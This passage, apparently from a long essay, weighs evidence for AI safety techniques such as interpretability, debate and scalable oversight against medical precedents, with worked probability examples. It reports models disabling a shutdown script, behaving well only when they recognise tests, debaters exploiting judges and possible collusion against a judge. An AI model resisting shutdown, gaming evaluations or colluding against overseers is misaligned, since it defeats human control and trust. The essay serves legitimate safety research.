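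All five benchmark developers knew that benchmarks go out of date, but only one regularly updated his. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published because he expected AI companies to absorb the prompts into their training data. The others cited cost or a lack of incentive. Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias and mental health rather than hidden goals. Their accounts still plausibly explain how a proxy could stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. The people who write the benchmarks often lack the records of real use that could expose the problem, which the companies hold.

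## What theory and mechanism can support without trials

People rely on many things that nobody has tested in a trial, because they understand how those things work. The usual example is the parachute. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine should organise and take part in a placebo-controlled trial.

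The evidence for parachutes is overwhelming without a trial. Almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, almost everyone who jumps with one survives, and basic physics explains the difference. A practice can therefore have evidence behind it without a trial. But people who defend another untested practice by comparing it to parachutes still have to show that their evidence is nearly as strong.

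Fifteen years later, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues ran the trial and reported it in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018). They asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. The 23 who took part, most of them investigators on the study, jumped from small planes and helicopters parked on the ground, at an average height of 0.6 metres. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the parachutes, which had no time to open, had no measurable benefit.

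The trial had practically no power to detect a benefit from parachutes, because participants jumped from a parked plane and nobody was in danger. Its null result therefore shouldn't change anyone's confidence in parachutes. Yeh and colleagues had calculated that 14 participants would give them 99% power, but they assumed jumps from 4,000 metres, with 99% of the backpack group dying or suffering major injuries and parachutes preventing 95% of that harm. Under those assumptions, and with a 5% false positive rate, a null result should lower a 50% confidence in parachutes to about 1%.

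Yeh and colleagues still consider randomised trials the gold standard for most new treatments, but they warn that doctors who already believe in a treatment may enrol only patients with little to gain from it. *Much ado about something*, a response in a debate over COVID-19 trials, argues that an uninformative trial can be worse than none, because many people treat any randomised trial as robust evidence.

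Researchers can make the same mistake by testing a deception detector on models with nothing to hide. The mistake would be harder to notice there, because anyone can see that a plane is parked, but researchers may not know whether any of their models were deceptive.

That uncertainty also gives defenders of a technique an easy excuse for every failure. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* (Xu and Prasad, 2022) gives the example of stents for narrowed kidney arteries. When trials found no benefit, supporters answered that doctors had kept the patients who most needed stents out of the trials. That could be true, but no randomised trial had found that the stents improved outcomes in any group of patients. Someone who defends a safety technique this way should be able to describe a test whose result they would accept.

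### How often claimed parachutes hold up

Xu and Prasad also checked whether doctors are right when they compare a practice to a parachute. They searched papers from 2016 to 2020 that cited either of the two parachute articles, and found 21 that made this comparison for a specific medical practice. Researchers had completed randomised trials of 14 of these practices. The trials supported five, refuted seven and gave mixed results for two. The refuted practices included giving vitamin D to critically ill patients who lacked it. One of the supported practices was treating spinal muscular atrophy with the drug nusinersen. Movement improved in 57% of patients who received it, compared with 26% of those who did not.

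In 2018, Hayes and colleagues had done the same for earlier papers. They found 35 practices, and randomised trials of 22 of them. The trials clearly supported six practices, rejected five and gave mixed results for five. Trials of the other six had stopped early or were still running. In Xu and Prasad's list, the practices that worked had benefits of 7 to 44 percentage points, compared with more than 99 for a parachute.

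These counts are probably a little harsh. Doctors compare a practice to a parachute when somebody doubts it, so the counts mostly leave out undisputed practices such as splinting broken legs. Some of the trials also didn't closely match the claim. Xu and Prasad set one paper's claim that scanning critically ill patients was common sense against a trial that compared immediate whole-body scans with more selective scanning. Both groups could have scans, so the trial couldn't refute the idea that scanning helps.

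People also dispute whether interpretability and scalable oversight work, so disputed medical practices are a fair comparison. If only about a third to a half of those practices prove effective when tested, an expert's feeling that a technique obviously works is a weak reason not to test it.

### The dispute over mechanisms in medicine

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to show that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors that could explain the correlation. On their view, researchers also have to show that some mechanism links the cause to the effect and could account for the correlation.

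*Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) defends this thesis by listing the ways a correlation can arise without causation. The sample may be too small, or a third factor may cause both things. Researchers may have measured so many outcomes that one was bound to correlate by chance. Two things may have risen over the same period for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Evidence of a mechanism helps rule out these explanations.

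Williamson gives the example of mobile phones. The largest study of phones and cancer found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and another large study, from Sweden, confirmed it. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism weak. It concluded that chance or bias was the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out that phones cause cancer.

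The thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not a full account of how it works. It still conflicts with the rankings of evidence that many doctors learn. Williamson reproduces a New York teaching hospital's ranking, which places animal and laboratory research below expert opinion. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom of its ranking.

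Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, objects that doctors often establish that a treatment works without knowing how. They used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and they still can't fully explain general anaesthesia. Patients can also die while doctors wait for a mechanism. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented deadly infections after childbirth, but other doctors rejected it, arguably because there was no germ theory yet to explain why the procedures worked. Wilde, a philosopher at the University of Kent, acknowledges that smoking looks like another counterexample, because scientists seem to have established that it causes lung cancer before establishing how.

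Howick's other objection is that plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. Doctors used such mechanisms to justify bloodletting, putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, and prescribing the heart drugs that turned out to kill people in the CAST trial. This objection matters more for AI safety because it applies to people who have little evidence beyond a mechanism.

Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for Russo and Williamson, because it seemed to have both kinds of support. Oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting, all of which should prevent heart attacks. Women who took the therapy had lower death rates in several studies. A randomised trial then suggested that it made women more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. Some researchers think it still protects women in their fifties, since many in the trial were over 60, but others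 doubt it. The earlier data had already shown that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide, which oestrogen can't prevent, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

One reason for such failures is that a treatment can affect the body by several routes at once. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat. Sildenafil failed as a treatment for high blood pressure but became famous as Viagra because of an unexpected effect.

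Williamson replied that he and Howick were partly discussing different things. Williamson meant evidence that a mechanism exists, which a clinical trial can provide, while Howick meant predicting a treatment's effects by reasoning from its mechanism. Howick answered that a good trial would then be enough by itself. Their disagreement is mostly about treatments that already have trials. A safety technique with a convincing mechanism but no measured benefit isn't established on Williamson's view, but it could be on Howick's, though only if the reasoning meets conditions that most medical reasoning fails.

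A mechanism can be useful before it establishes that a technique works. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* describes the view that well-informed reasoning about mechanisms leads researchers to propose claims that are better justified from the start. If 10% of techniques tried at random would work, and 25% of those with a well-understood mechanism would, then the mechanism is a good reason to test a technique, but 75% of such techniques would still fail, so it is not enough to rely on. Williamson also distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can be sensible when the action takes few resources or doing nothing is dangerous.

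### When a mechanism has been enough

Howick thinks mechanism alone can justify a treatment if researchers have identified every important step between the treatment and the benefit, know how each step responds to the treatment, and have allowed for chance and complexity. His example is radiotherapy for large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Good studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. A smaller obstruction lets more air through, so patients should breathe more easily. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that patients did breathe more easily. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

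Researchers had already measured most of the steps in the goitre argument, so it did not rest on theory alone. They knew how much radiotherapy shrank goitres, and had looked for harmful effects. They also knew of one effect in the opposite direction, a temporary swelling of the thyroid. Only the last step, that a wider airway makes breathing easier, was untested, and it followed from simple mechanics.

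The parachute and goitre examples suggest that people can do without a trial of the whole treatment when its effect is large, it works through a short chain of causes, and no plausible side effect could cancel the benefit.

A large effect matters because small hidden biases can't easily produce it. If a treatment cuts deaths tenfold, overlooked differences between patients probably don't explain it. A short chain matters because doubts accumulate. Someone who is 90% sure of each link, and considers the links independent, should be 81% sure of a chain with two links but only 43% sure of one with eight. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* quotes the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard on scabies, where the chain is very short. A parasite causes the itch, so killing the parasite cures it. Bernard thought this cure worked every time, but few treatments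 have such a simple mechanism.

Interpretability doesn't meet these conditions when its purpose is to find deception that nobody suspects. For it to work, the deception has to leave a trace in the model's activations, the tool has to detect that trace, someone has to recognise what it means, and the developers have to remove the deception and not just the trace. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly with planted faults, and found small or inconsistent benefits. The tool could also do harm in obvious ways. Training a model against it could teach the model to hide its deception, and a company that gets a clean reading could take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

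Some narrower uses come much closer to the goitre case, with data for most of the chain and simple reasoning for the rest. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness, they could see the rate of misbehaviour change in the same tests. When a linear probe flags harmful requests, the system only has to refuse them, and the probe's accuracy is easy to measure.

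Debate also depends on a long chain of steps. The critic has to find the flaw and explain it in a form the judge can check, the judge has to check it correctly, and training on the verdicts has to make the model more honest. That training could instead make the model more persuasive, which would help it win when it is wrong. The measured benefits of debate have been moderate and depend heavily on the judge. Debate has one advantage over medicine, because researchers write its rules and can prove things about them.

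### How the proofs about debate work

The original proposal for debate by Irving, Christiano and Amodei included an argument from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much work a problem takes. Suppose an AI makes a claim that depends on ten smaller claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for six levels. To check everything, a judge would have to examine a million claims at the lowest level.

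In a debate, one AI breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the judge has to check only one sub-claim directly. The opponent picks a sub-claim that it says is false, the first AI defends that one by breaking it down further, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check. If the original claim is false and the breakdown is valid, at least one sub-claim must be false at every level, so an opponent that always picks a false one will end at a claim the judge can see is false. If the original claim is true, an honest AI never has to defend a false sub-claim. In complexity theory terms, a judge limited to polynomial-time work can settle any problem in the very large class PSPACE, provided that both debaters play perfectly.

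Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this proof, which assumes perfect play, applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when computing power is limited. A dishonest debater can produce an argument that its opponent has no efficient way to refute. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument fails. If it has to guess, it will pick a sound step 999 times in 1,000 and appear to have lost.

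In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this problem with a protocol, or set of rules for the debate, that works for debaters with limited computing power but only on a narrower class of problems. Their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, covers a broader class, in which small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn the main claim. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest debater could still win on some of them. The protocol also guarantees only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in a complicated way.

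Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a protocol in October 2026 that covers the same problems and removes both weaknesses. In their running example, an AI called Alice has done social science research, and another called Bob looks for flaws in it. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this claim if most correct published papers on the subject support it.

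Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If her claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. In general, when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers and the truth is at most half, his chance is at least

(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4

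Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her. One false paper would overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem on a small scale. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, so she has to find one that would survive a few errors.

The paper measures fragility with a number called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For an argument in which every step has to be right, ρ is simply the number of steps. Whatever the form of the argument, Bob can calculate how often to pick each sub-claim so that his chance of landing on a false one is at least 1/ρ. The debate then continues on the sub-claim he picked. After d levels, a human judge checks the one that remains, and Bob has caught a false claim with probability at least

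(1/ρ)^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate catches a false claim at least one time in 64, so the debaters repeat the whole procedure. Running 191 debates catches the false claim with 95% probability. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so this takes 191 judgments. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking the whole tree would mean checking 970,299 claims. But the number of debates needed grows quickly with depth, reaching about three million at ten levels.

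Honesty is now the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than under the 2025 protocol. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgments only as answers to questions and assumes nothing about how people reach them. If the best breakdown of a claim has sensitivity ρ at each level, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human judgments.

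### What the proofs leave to be tested

The theorems depend on several assumptions that mathematics can't check.

- The question breaks down into sub-claims that settle it, with room for a few errors. Some true claims may have only fragile arguments, and an honest Alice would lose when defending those. Nobody knows how many questions about research plans or the safety of a new model break down this way.
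- Everyone agrees at the start how the sub-claims settle the main claim, and people can tell a valid breakdown from an invalid one.
- Alice can find the right breakdown when she is honest, and Bob actually tries to win. Two copies of one model might cooperate against the judge instead.
- Training produces debaters that follow the best strategy. A proof that honesty wins doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and earlier experiments already include debaters that learned to exploit a judge.
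- The human judge gives the right answer about the last small claim.

The assumption about the judge is probably the most doubtful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct, so in the mathematics the judge can't be wrong. If a real judge were wrong 1% of the time, and a claim were rejected after losing a single debate, a true claim would have an 85% chance of being rejected over 191 debates. Asking several judges would help with careless mistakes but not with a misconception they share.

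Some evidence suggests that people find these small judgments difficult. The same paper cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied too much for the combined verdict to be reliable.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* presents a protocol that accounts for human error when a person questions a single AI. Suppose the AI says that a conference schedule satisfies all 50 of its requirements. If the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule will fail at least one time in 50, whatever the AI says. More checks make the organiser less likely to accept a faulty schedule, but also more likely to reject a good one by mistake. If each round has a 95% chance that the AI answers adequately and the organiser checks correctly, a good schedule has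 a 77% chance of passing five rounds. The guarantees hold only if there are reliable figures for these errors, which are possible to get for a schedule but much harder to get for a claim about a model's intentions.

A proof also covers only what happens inside the debate. A model that argues honestly under these rules could still behave differently once it has real power and no opponent, as in Karnofsky's King Lear problem.

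The obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described, gave reason to worry that no rules would let an honest debater with limited computing power win on hard questions. The proofs remove that worry for one class of questions. They also show experimenters what to measure, such as how fragile the arguments in real debates are and how often judges get the final claim wrong. Existing experiments have hardly tested the step-by-step descent that the theory depends on, since judges in one of the best of them did just as well with only the critic's opening statement.

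### When nobody can find an alternative

Supporters of a technique sometimes argue by elimination. For example, they say that behavioural tests can't expose a model that is waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave, so only interpretability could work, and people should therefore have some confidence that it will. Philosophers call this the no alternatives argument, and Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave it a Bayesian form in a 2015 paper of that name. In the best-known case, many physicists trust string theory without experimental tests, partly because they have found no rival that does as well.

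Let T be the hypothesis that a theory is right, and let F be the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and failed. Dawid and his co-authors connect the two through the number of good alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and a search is also more likely to fail. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few alternatives, and so that the theory is right:

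P(T | F) > P(T)

The search may also have failed because the alternatives are hard to find. Unless that fully explains the failure, the theory gains some support, but the proof doesn't establish how much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a theory has no alternatives, and that it is 80% likely to be right if it has none and 20% likely if it has some. Its overall probability is 38%. A failed search raises that to 48% if the search would miss existing alternatives half the time, but only to 39% if it would miss them 95% of the time.

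The proof assumes that a theory is more likely to be right when it has fewer rivals. That is reasonable in physics, where some account of how particles behave must be true, but a safety problem may have no solution.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no technique can detect strategic deception, and a 50% chance that exactly one of five equally likely candidates can. Each candidate then has a 10% chance of working. If researchers rule out four of them, the fifth's chance rises to 17%, but the chance that no technique works rises from 50% to 83%. If they had known from the start that one of the five worked, ruling out four would have made them certain that the fifth did.

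Even this small gain depends on the techniques being mutually exclusive, and real ones aren't. If deception leaves clear traces, several methods will probably find them, and if it leaves none, all of them will probably fail. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being tractable. Interpretability has a 50% chance of working if it is tractable and a 5% chance if it isn't, or 27.5% overall. A search for another working technique has a 60% chance of succeeding if the problem is tractable and a 5% chance if it isn't. If the search fails, the chance that interpretability works falls to about 18%, so in this example the lack of alternatives is evidence against interpretability.

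"Nothing else could work" can still be a good reason to fund interpretability research, because an unlikely solution is worth more when there are no others, but it isn't a reason to believe that the research has succeeded or will succeed. The premise is also doubtful. Few people have looked for alternatives for long, and Nanda has already proposed several behavioural tests that don't need access to a model's activations. Developers, unlike physicists, can also avoid relying on what they can't verify. Aviation engineers who couldn't verify that software was nearly perfect could design aircraft that didn't need it to be, and a company that can't verify a model's honesty can choose not to use it where honesty is essential.

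## What the record of research and use shows

Skeptics of interpretability often argue that if it were going to make AI systems safer, someone would have shown this after more than a decade of research. The strength of this argument depends on how much a useful technique should have achieved in that time.

### The argument from a poor record

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the hope behind it, that researchers could find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that companies and research institutes have spent about fifteen years and millions of dollars on such projects, with "roughly nonexistent"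 returns.

They also have a theoretical reason to expect failure. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of a billion or more. If such compression were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. A looser summary is possible but would omit the unusual cases, where many of the dangers arise.

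This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour. A mechanic can tell a driver why the car won't start without describing the rest of the engine. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built themselves. Potts thinks this should make them easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

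Hendrycks and Hiscott rely more on the record than on the theory. They think the attention the field gets should depend on its results, not mainly on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They would cut its resources and plan as if it won't work out, but they don't want all the research to stop. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken those patterns to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of which approach should get funding.

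### Whether the five cases were fair tests

Hendrycks and Hiscott give five examples of interpretability research that caused excitement and then disappointed people.

Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, is the oldest of these techniques. Researchers produced pictures that strongly activate each neuron in an image classifier, to work out what the neuron responds to. Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things, and most pictures that hadn't been hand-picked were too strange to interpret. A later study found that ordinary photographs explained the neurons better. This was a fair test because it compared the pictures with a simple alternative that did the same job. But it isn't evidence that the neurons are impossible to understand, since the photographs helped.

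Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a model's decision. When researchers set some of a model's layers to random values, the maps barely changed. This is a fair and damaging criticism, because a map that looks much the same for a trained network and a partly randomized one can't be showing what the network learned. However, a saliency map describes the input, not the neurons or circuits that process it, so it hardly counts as mechanistic interpretability by Hendrycks and Hiscott's own definition.

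In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron in BERT and found a compelling pattern, but it was absent when they tried a second dataset. This was a fair test, because any claim that a neuron has a single role should hold on new data. The result is evidence against judging a neuron by its strongest examples in one dataset, a mistake researchers can avoid by using several datasets.

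The fourth case is the most ambiguous. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to perform one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved, and the researchers had found only part of an explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott also object to the amount of work this took, but that objection may not last, because AI agents can now do some of the work.

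Sparse autoencoders, the last case, had the fairest tests, but as noted earlier, the linear probe that beat them is an interpretability tool too.

Most of these were good tests of specific claims, and researchers in or near the field ran many of them. But it is hard to interpret five failures without knowing how many projects they came from. If researchers had tried 100 projects, a critic could find five failures whether the field was promising or hopeless. The number of successes would be much more informative. If 10% of projects succeed in a promising field and 1% in a hopeless one, the chance that all 100 fail is about 0.003% in the promising field and 37% in the hopeless one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's case therefore depends mostly on their claim that there have been almost no returns, and a few real successes would weaken it more than another five failures would strengthen it.

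### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had many of the same disappointments but drew a milder conclusion. It lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and announced in December that it had also stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team said it had moved away from sparse autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them, though it did not consider them useless.

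The team thought it had made tactical mistakes in 2024. It had judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with only a few active features. A perfect score would have been valuable, but nobody knew what a small improvement in an imperfect score meant. The team learned more by trying to put the autoencoders to use. They did badly in the probing experiments described earlier, but they helped researchers discover things nobody had specified in advance, such as a model's internal representation of whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

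The team now tries simple methods first. In one investigation, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. But when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Once they told it that the shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied. They had been prepared to examine the model's internals and never needed to. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.)

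A team with limited time will leave a technique with a 30% chance of success for one with a 50% chance, so this team's change of course doesn't show that full reverse-engineering can't work. The team says it can't rule out success with more time, and its members disagree about how much of the field should keep trying. But the team had reason to hope that its earlier work would pay off, so its judgment that the field was over-investing is better evidence than the same judgment from a long-time sceptic.

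### Whether important research looks useful beforehand

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected to the team's new approach. He thinks asking how research will have an impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify in advance how the most important breakthroughs will have an impact. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

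Ngo is probably right about Newton and Darwin, but he chose them because they succeeded. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, which had no more obvious practical use than his mechanics and produced nothing comparable. Someone would have to study the failures too to find out whether a lack of visible uses is a good sign, a bad sign or neither.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 research programmes lead to a major discovery, and that 9 of those 10 had no visible use beforehand. Ngo's examples support this kind of claim. If 891 of the 990 failures also had no visible use, then 9 of the 900 programmes without one led to a major discovery, which is 1%, the same rate as for all programmes. The fact that interpretability's uses are unclear is no reason to dismiss it or to expect a breakthrough from it.

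Potts's examples have the same problem. He ends his essay by listing theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks, which people once considered obscure and irrelevant but which turned out to be very important. Many more obscure fields stayed obscure, but few readers would recognise their names.

Neural networks are the best of these examples for interpretability's defenders. Sceptics could cite years of disappointing results as well as a lack of obvious uses, but they were still wrong, which shows that a poor record can reverse. Neural networks improved after researchers got far more data and computing power, so it is reasonable to ask whether anything similar has changed for interpretability. If nothing has, failed predictions, such as the DeepMind team's prediction about how well sparse autoencoder probes would generalise, remain evidence against the ideas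 behind them.

*Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a rap about interpretability research, compares the field with post-training, the later stages of training that make a model useful as an assistant. Post-training researchers had setbacks too, but they kept working without declaring a crisis and made progress. The comparison is a fair criticism of the mood in interpretability research, but a less convincing reason for confidence, because post-training researchers could see whether their models were getting better, and interpretability researchers often can't see whether they are making progress. The notes also acknowledge that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering models.

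Ngo's critics in the discussion replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's team had already partly conceded his point. It agreed that curiosity-driven research might produce the most important insights, but said the hard part is working out which ideas deserve years of persistence. The team sets a time limit, often two weeks, and then checks whether an idea has produced anything testable. That rule would have suited Darwin's work poorly, but it means someone will notice when an idea isn't working.

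### Benefits already delivered

Potts's other reply is that interpretability has already been useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing a network's decisions to find one of the best image classifiers of its time. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to better designs for a competing type of model. Researchers who studied how models represent word order found ways for models to handle much longer texts. Potts says he could make a very long list of such examples.

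These benefits contradict the claim that the field has produced nothing, but they make models more capable, not safer. Potts also counts informal studies of how networks behave as interpretability if they helped someone improve a model. By that definition, almost anyone who improves a network after studying it has used interpretability, so it is hard to imagine a record that could count against the field.

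Potts thinks interpretability "has not really come close" to its goal in safety. He gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy or detected the problem early by examining the model's internals. Potts writes that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it could help with safety, but he had no success story to point to.

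Potts's view of what to do in the short run was therefore close to the critics'. In a piece published on 8 August 2025, he wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to fail eventually. One such test failed within two months of publication.

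### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best example of interpretability helping with safety is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested.

They did this with a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers usually find one by averaging a model's activations on two sets of text, such as text that looks like a test and text that doesn't, and subtracting one average from the other. They can weaken the concept by subtracting the vector from the activations as the model runs.

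Steering was useful here because the obvious alternative, a more realistic test, is hard to build. DeepMind's team noted that the model could recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests. The team couldn't think of a method it expected to work better than steering. It also said that in 2024 it would have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier, but they didn't beat the simple vector.

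The strength of the 8% result as evidence depends on what else the steering changed. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests, so that suppressing this recognition revealed its usual behaviour. But the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused misbehaviour that would not otherwise have occurred. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the model was well behaved or was only responding to the tests. They expect steering to raise the rate of misbehaviour 80% of the time if the model was only responding to the tests, and 20% of the time, as a side effect, if it was well behaved. The observed rise then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and increases their confidence that the model was only responding to the tests from 50% to 80%.

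Researchers can improve on this by steering with equally strong vectors for unrelated concepts. If those rarely change the rate, a side effect becomes a less likely explanation. Lowering its probability from 20% to 5% would raise the ratio to 16 and the confidence to 94%. DeepMind's team thinks a side effect probably doesn't explain the result, but lists it as something to check. The team also says the vector may have captured awareness of fictional scenarios more than awareness of tests.

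Even with these doubts, the audit is a counterexample to the claim that interpretability has had almost no returns. Researchers used a leading commercial model's internals to show that a behavioural test had given a misleading result. This is more than most of Potts's examples achieved for safety. But it is only one audit, and it started with a behavioural clue, a suspicious drop to exactly zero. Researchers used the tools to confirm and measure a problem that people already had reason to suspect.

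Both sides of the dispute can claim this success. DeepMind's team classes the audit as a use of model internals but not really as interpretability, because the researchers mainly wanted to control the model rather than understand it. Suppressing a concept across many neurons is also very close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. So the audit is good evidence that access to a model's internals can be useful for safety, but it gives much less support to the older project of mapping every neuron and circuit, which Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted to cut.

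Anthropic reported the audit in the model's system card, the developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks. The same group of researchers later examined Claude Opus 4.5. A system card that mentions interpretability is evidence that the company used it, but not that it helped, and companies will prefer to describe investigations that found something. The most informative entries are those like the Sonnet 4.5 result, which show what the developer would have concluded without the tool.

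### Oversight in production

Scalable oversight has even less of a record in commercial use. No leading company is documented as using such protocols in production, according to a single sentence in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an October 2026 paper about whether AI researchers understand their own projects. That claim isn't based on a survey of companies, so there may be exceptions.

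Whether scalable oversight is already used in practice depends on what the term covers. Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly on feedback from other AI models since 2022, in place of some human judgments. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to help its human trainers find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Both methods stretch limited human supervision, which is what the term originally meant. Anthropic also uses automatic reviews to check its programming agents' work, and some developers monitor agents with control techniques, which are meant to work even if the agents try to get around them. None of these methods is a debate between two AIs with a weaker judge. The claim that scalable oversight isn't used in practice is therefore plausible for the protocols that researchers have studied most, but too strong if it covers every use of AI to supervise AI.

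The lack of a documented case of a company using debate might mean that debate doesn't work. Companies might also find it too slow, judge answers well enough by other means, or use it without telling anyone. Suppose companies have little need for debate. The chance that one of them would have documented using it by now might be 10% if debate works and 2% if it doesn't. The lack of a documented case would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.92 and should lower a 50% confidence in debate only to 48%. If companies badly needed debate, those chances might be 60% and 10%, and the lack of a documented case should lower confidence from 50% to 31%.

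The need seems to be growing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Dan Selsam of OpenAI says he barely looks at raw code anymore, and a colleague who posts as roon says researchers have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read the first copy's output. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. Companies would have good reason to adopt debate now if it were ready to use.

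But these companies are mostly short of time, and debate was designed to help people judge work they can't evaluate on their own. According to *Comprehension Audits*, the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. A protocol that needs many human judgments to check one claim would add to their backlog. A company could reasonably pass over debate for this reason and still want it later, for work that nobody on its staff can assess.

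If a company did adopt debate, that would be only modest evidence that it works. Many doctors prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeats before the CAST trial showed that the drugs were killing patients. A company can adopt an automatic reviewer because it saves time, without knowing how many serious faults it misses. Use becomes good evidence when someone records what the overseers caught and missed, and compares the results with what would have happened without them.

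### Cammarata's essay on readable neurons

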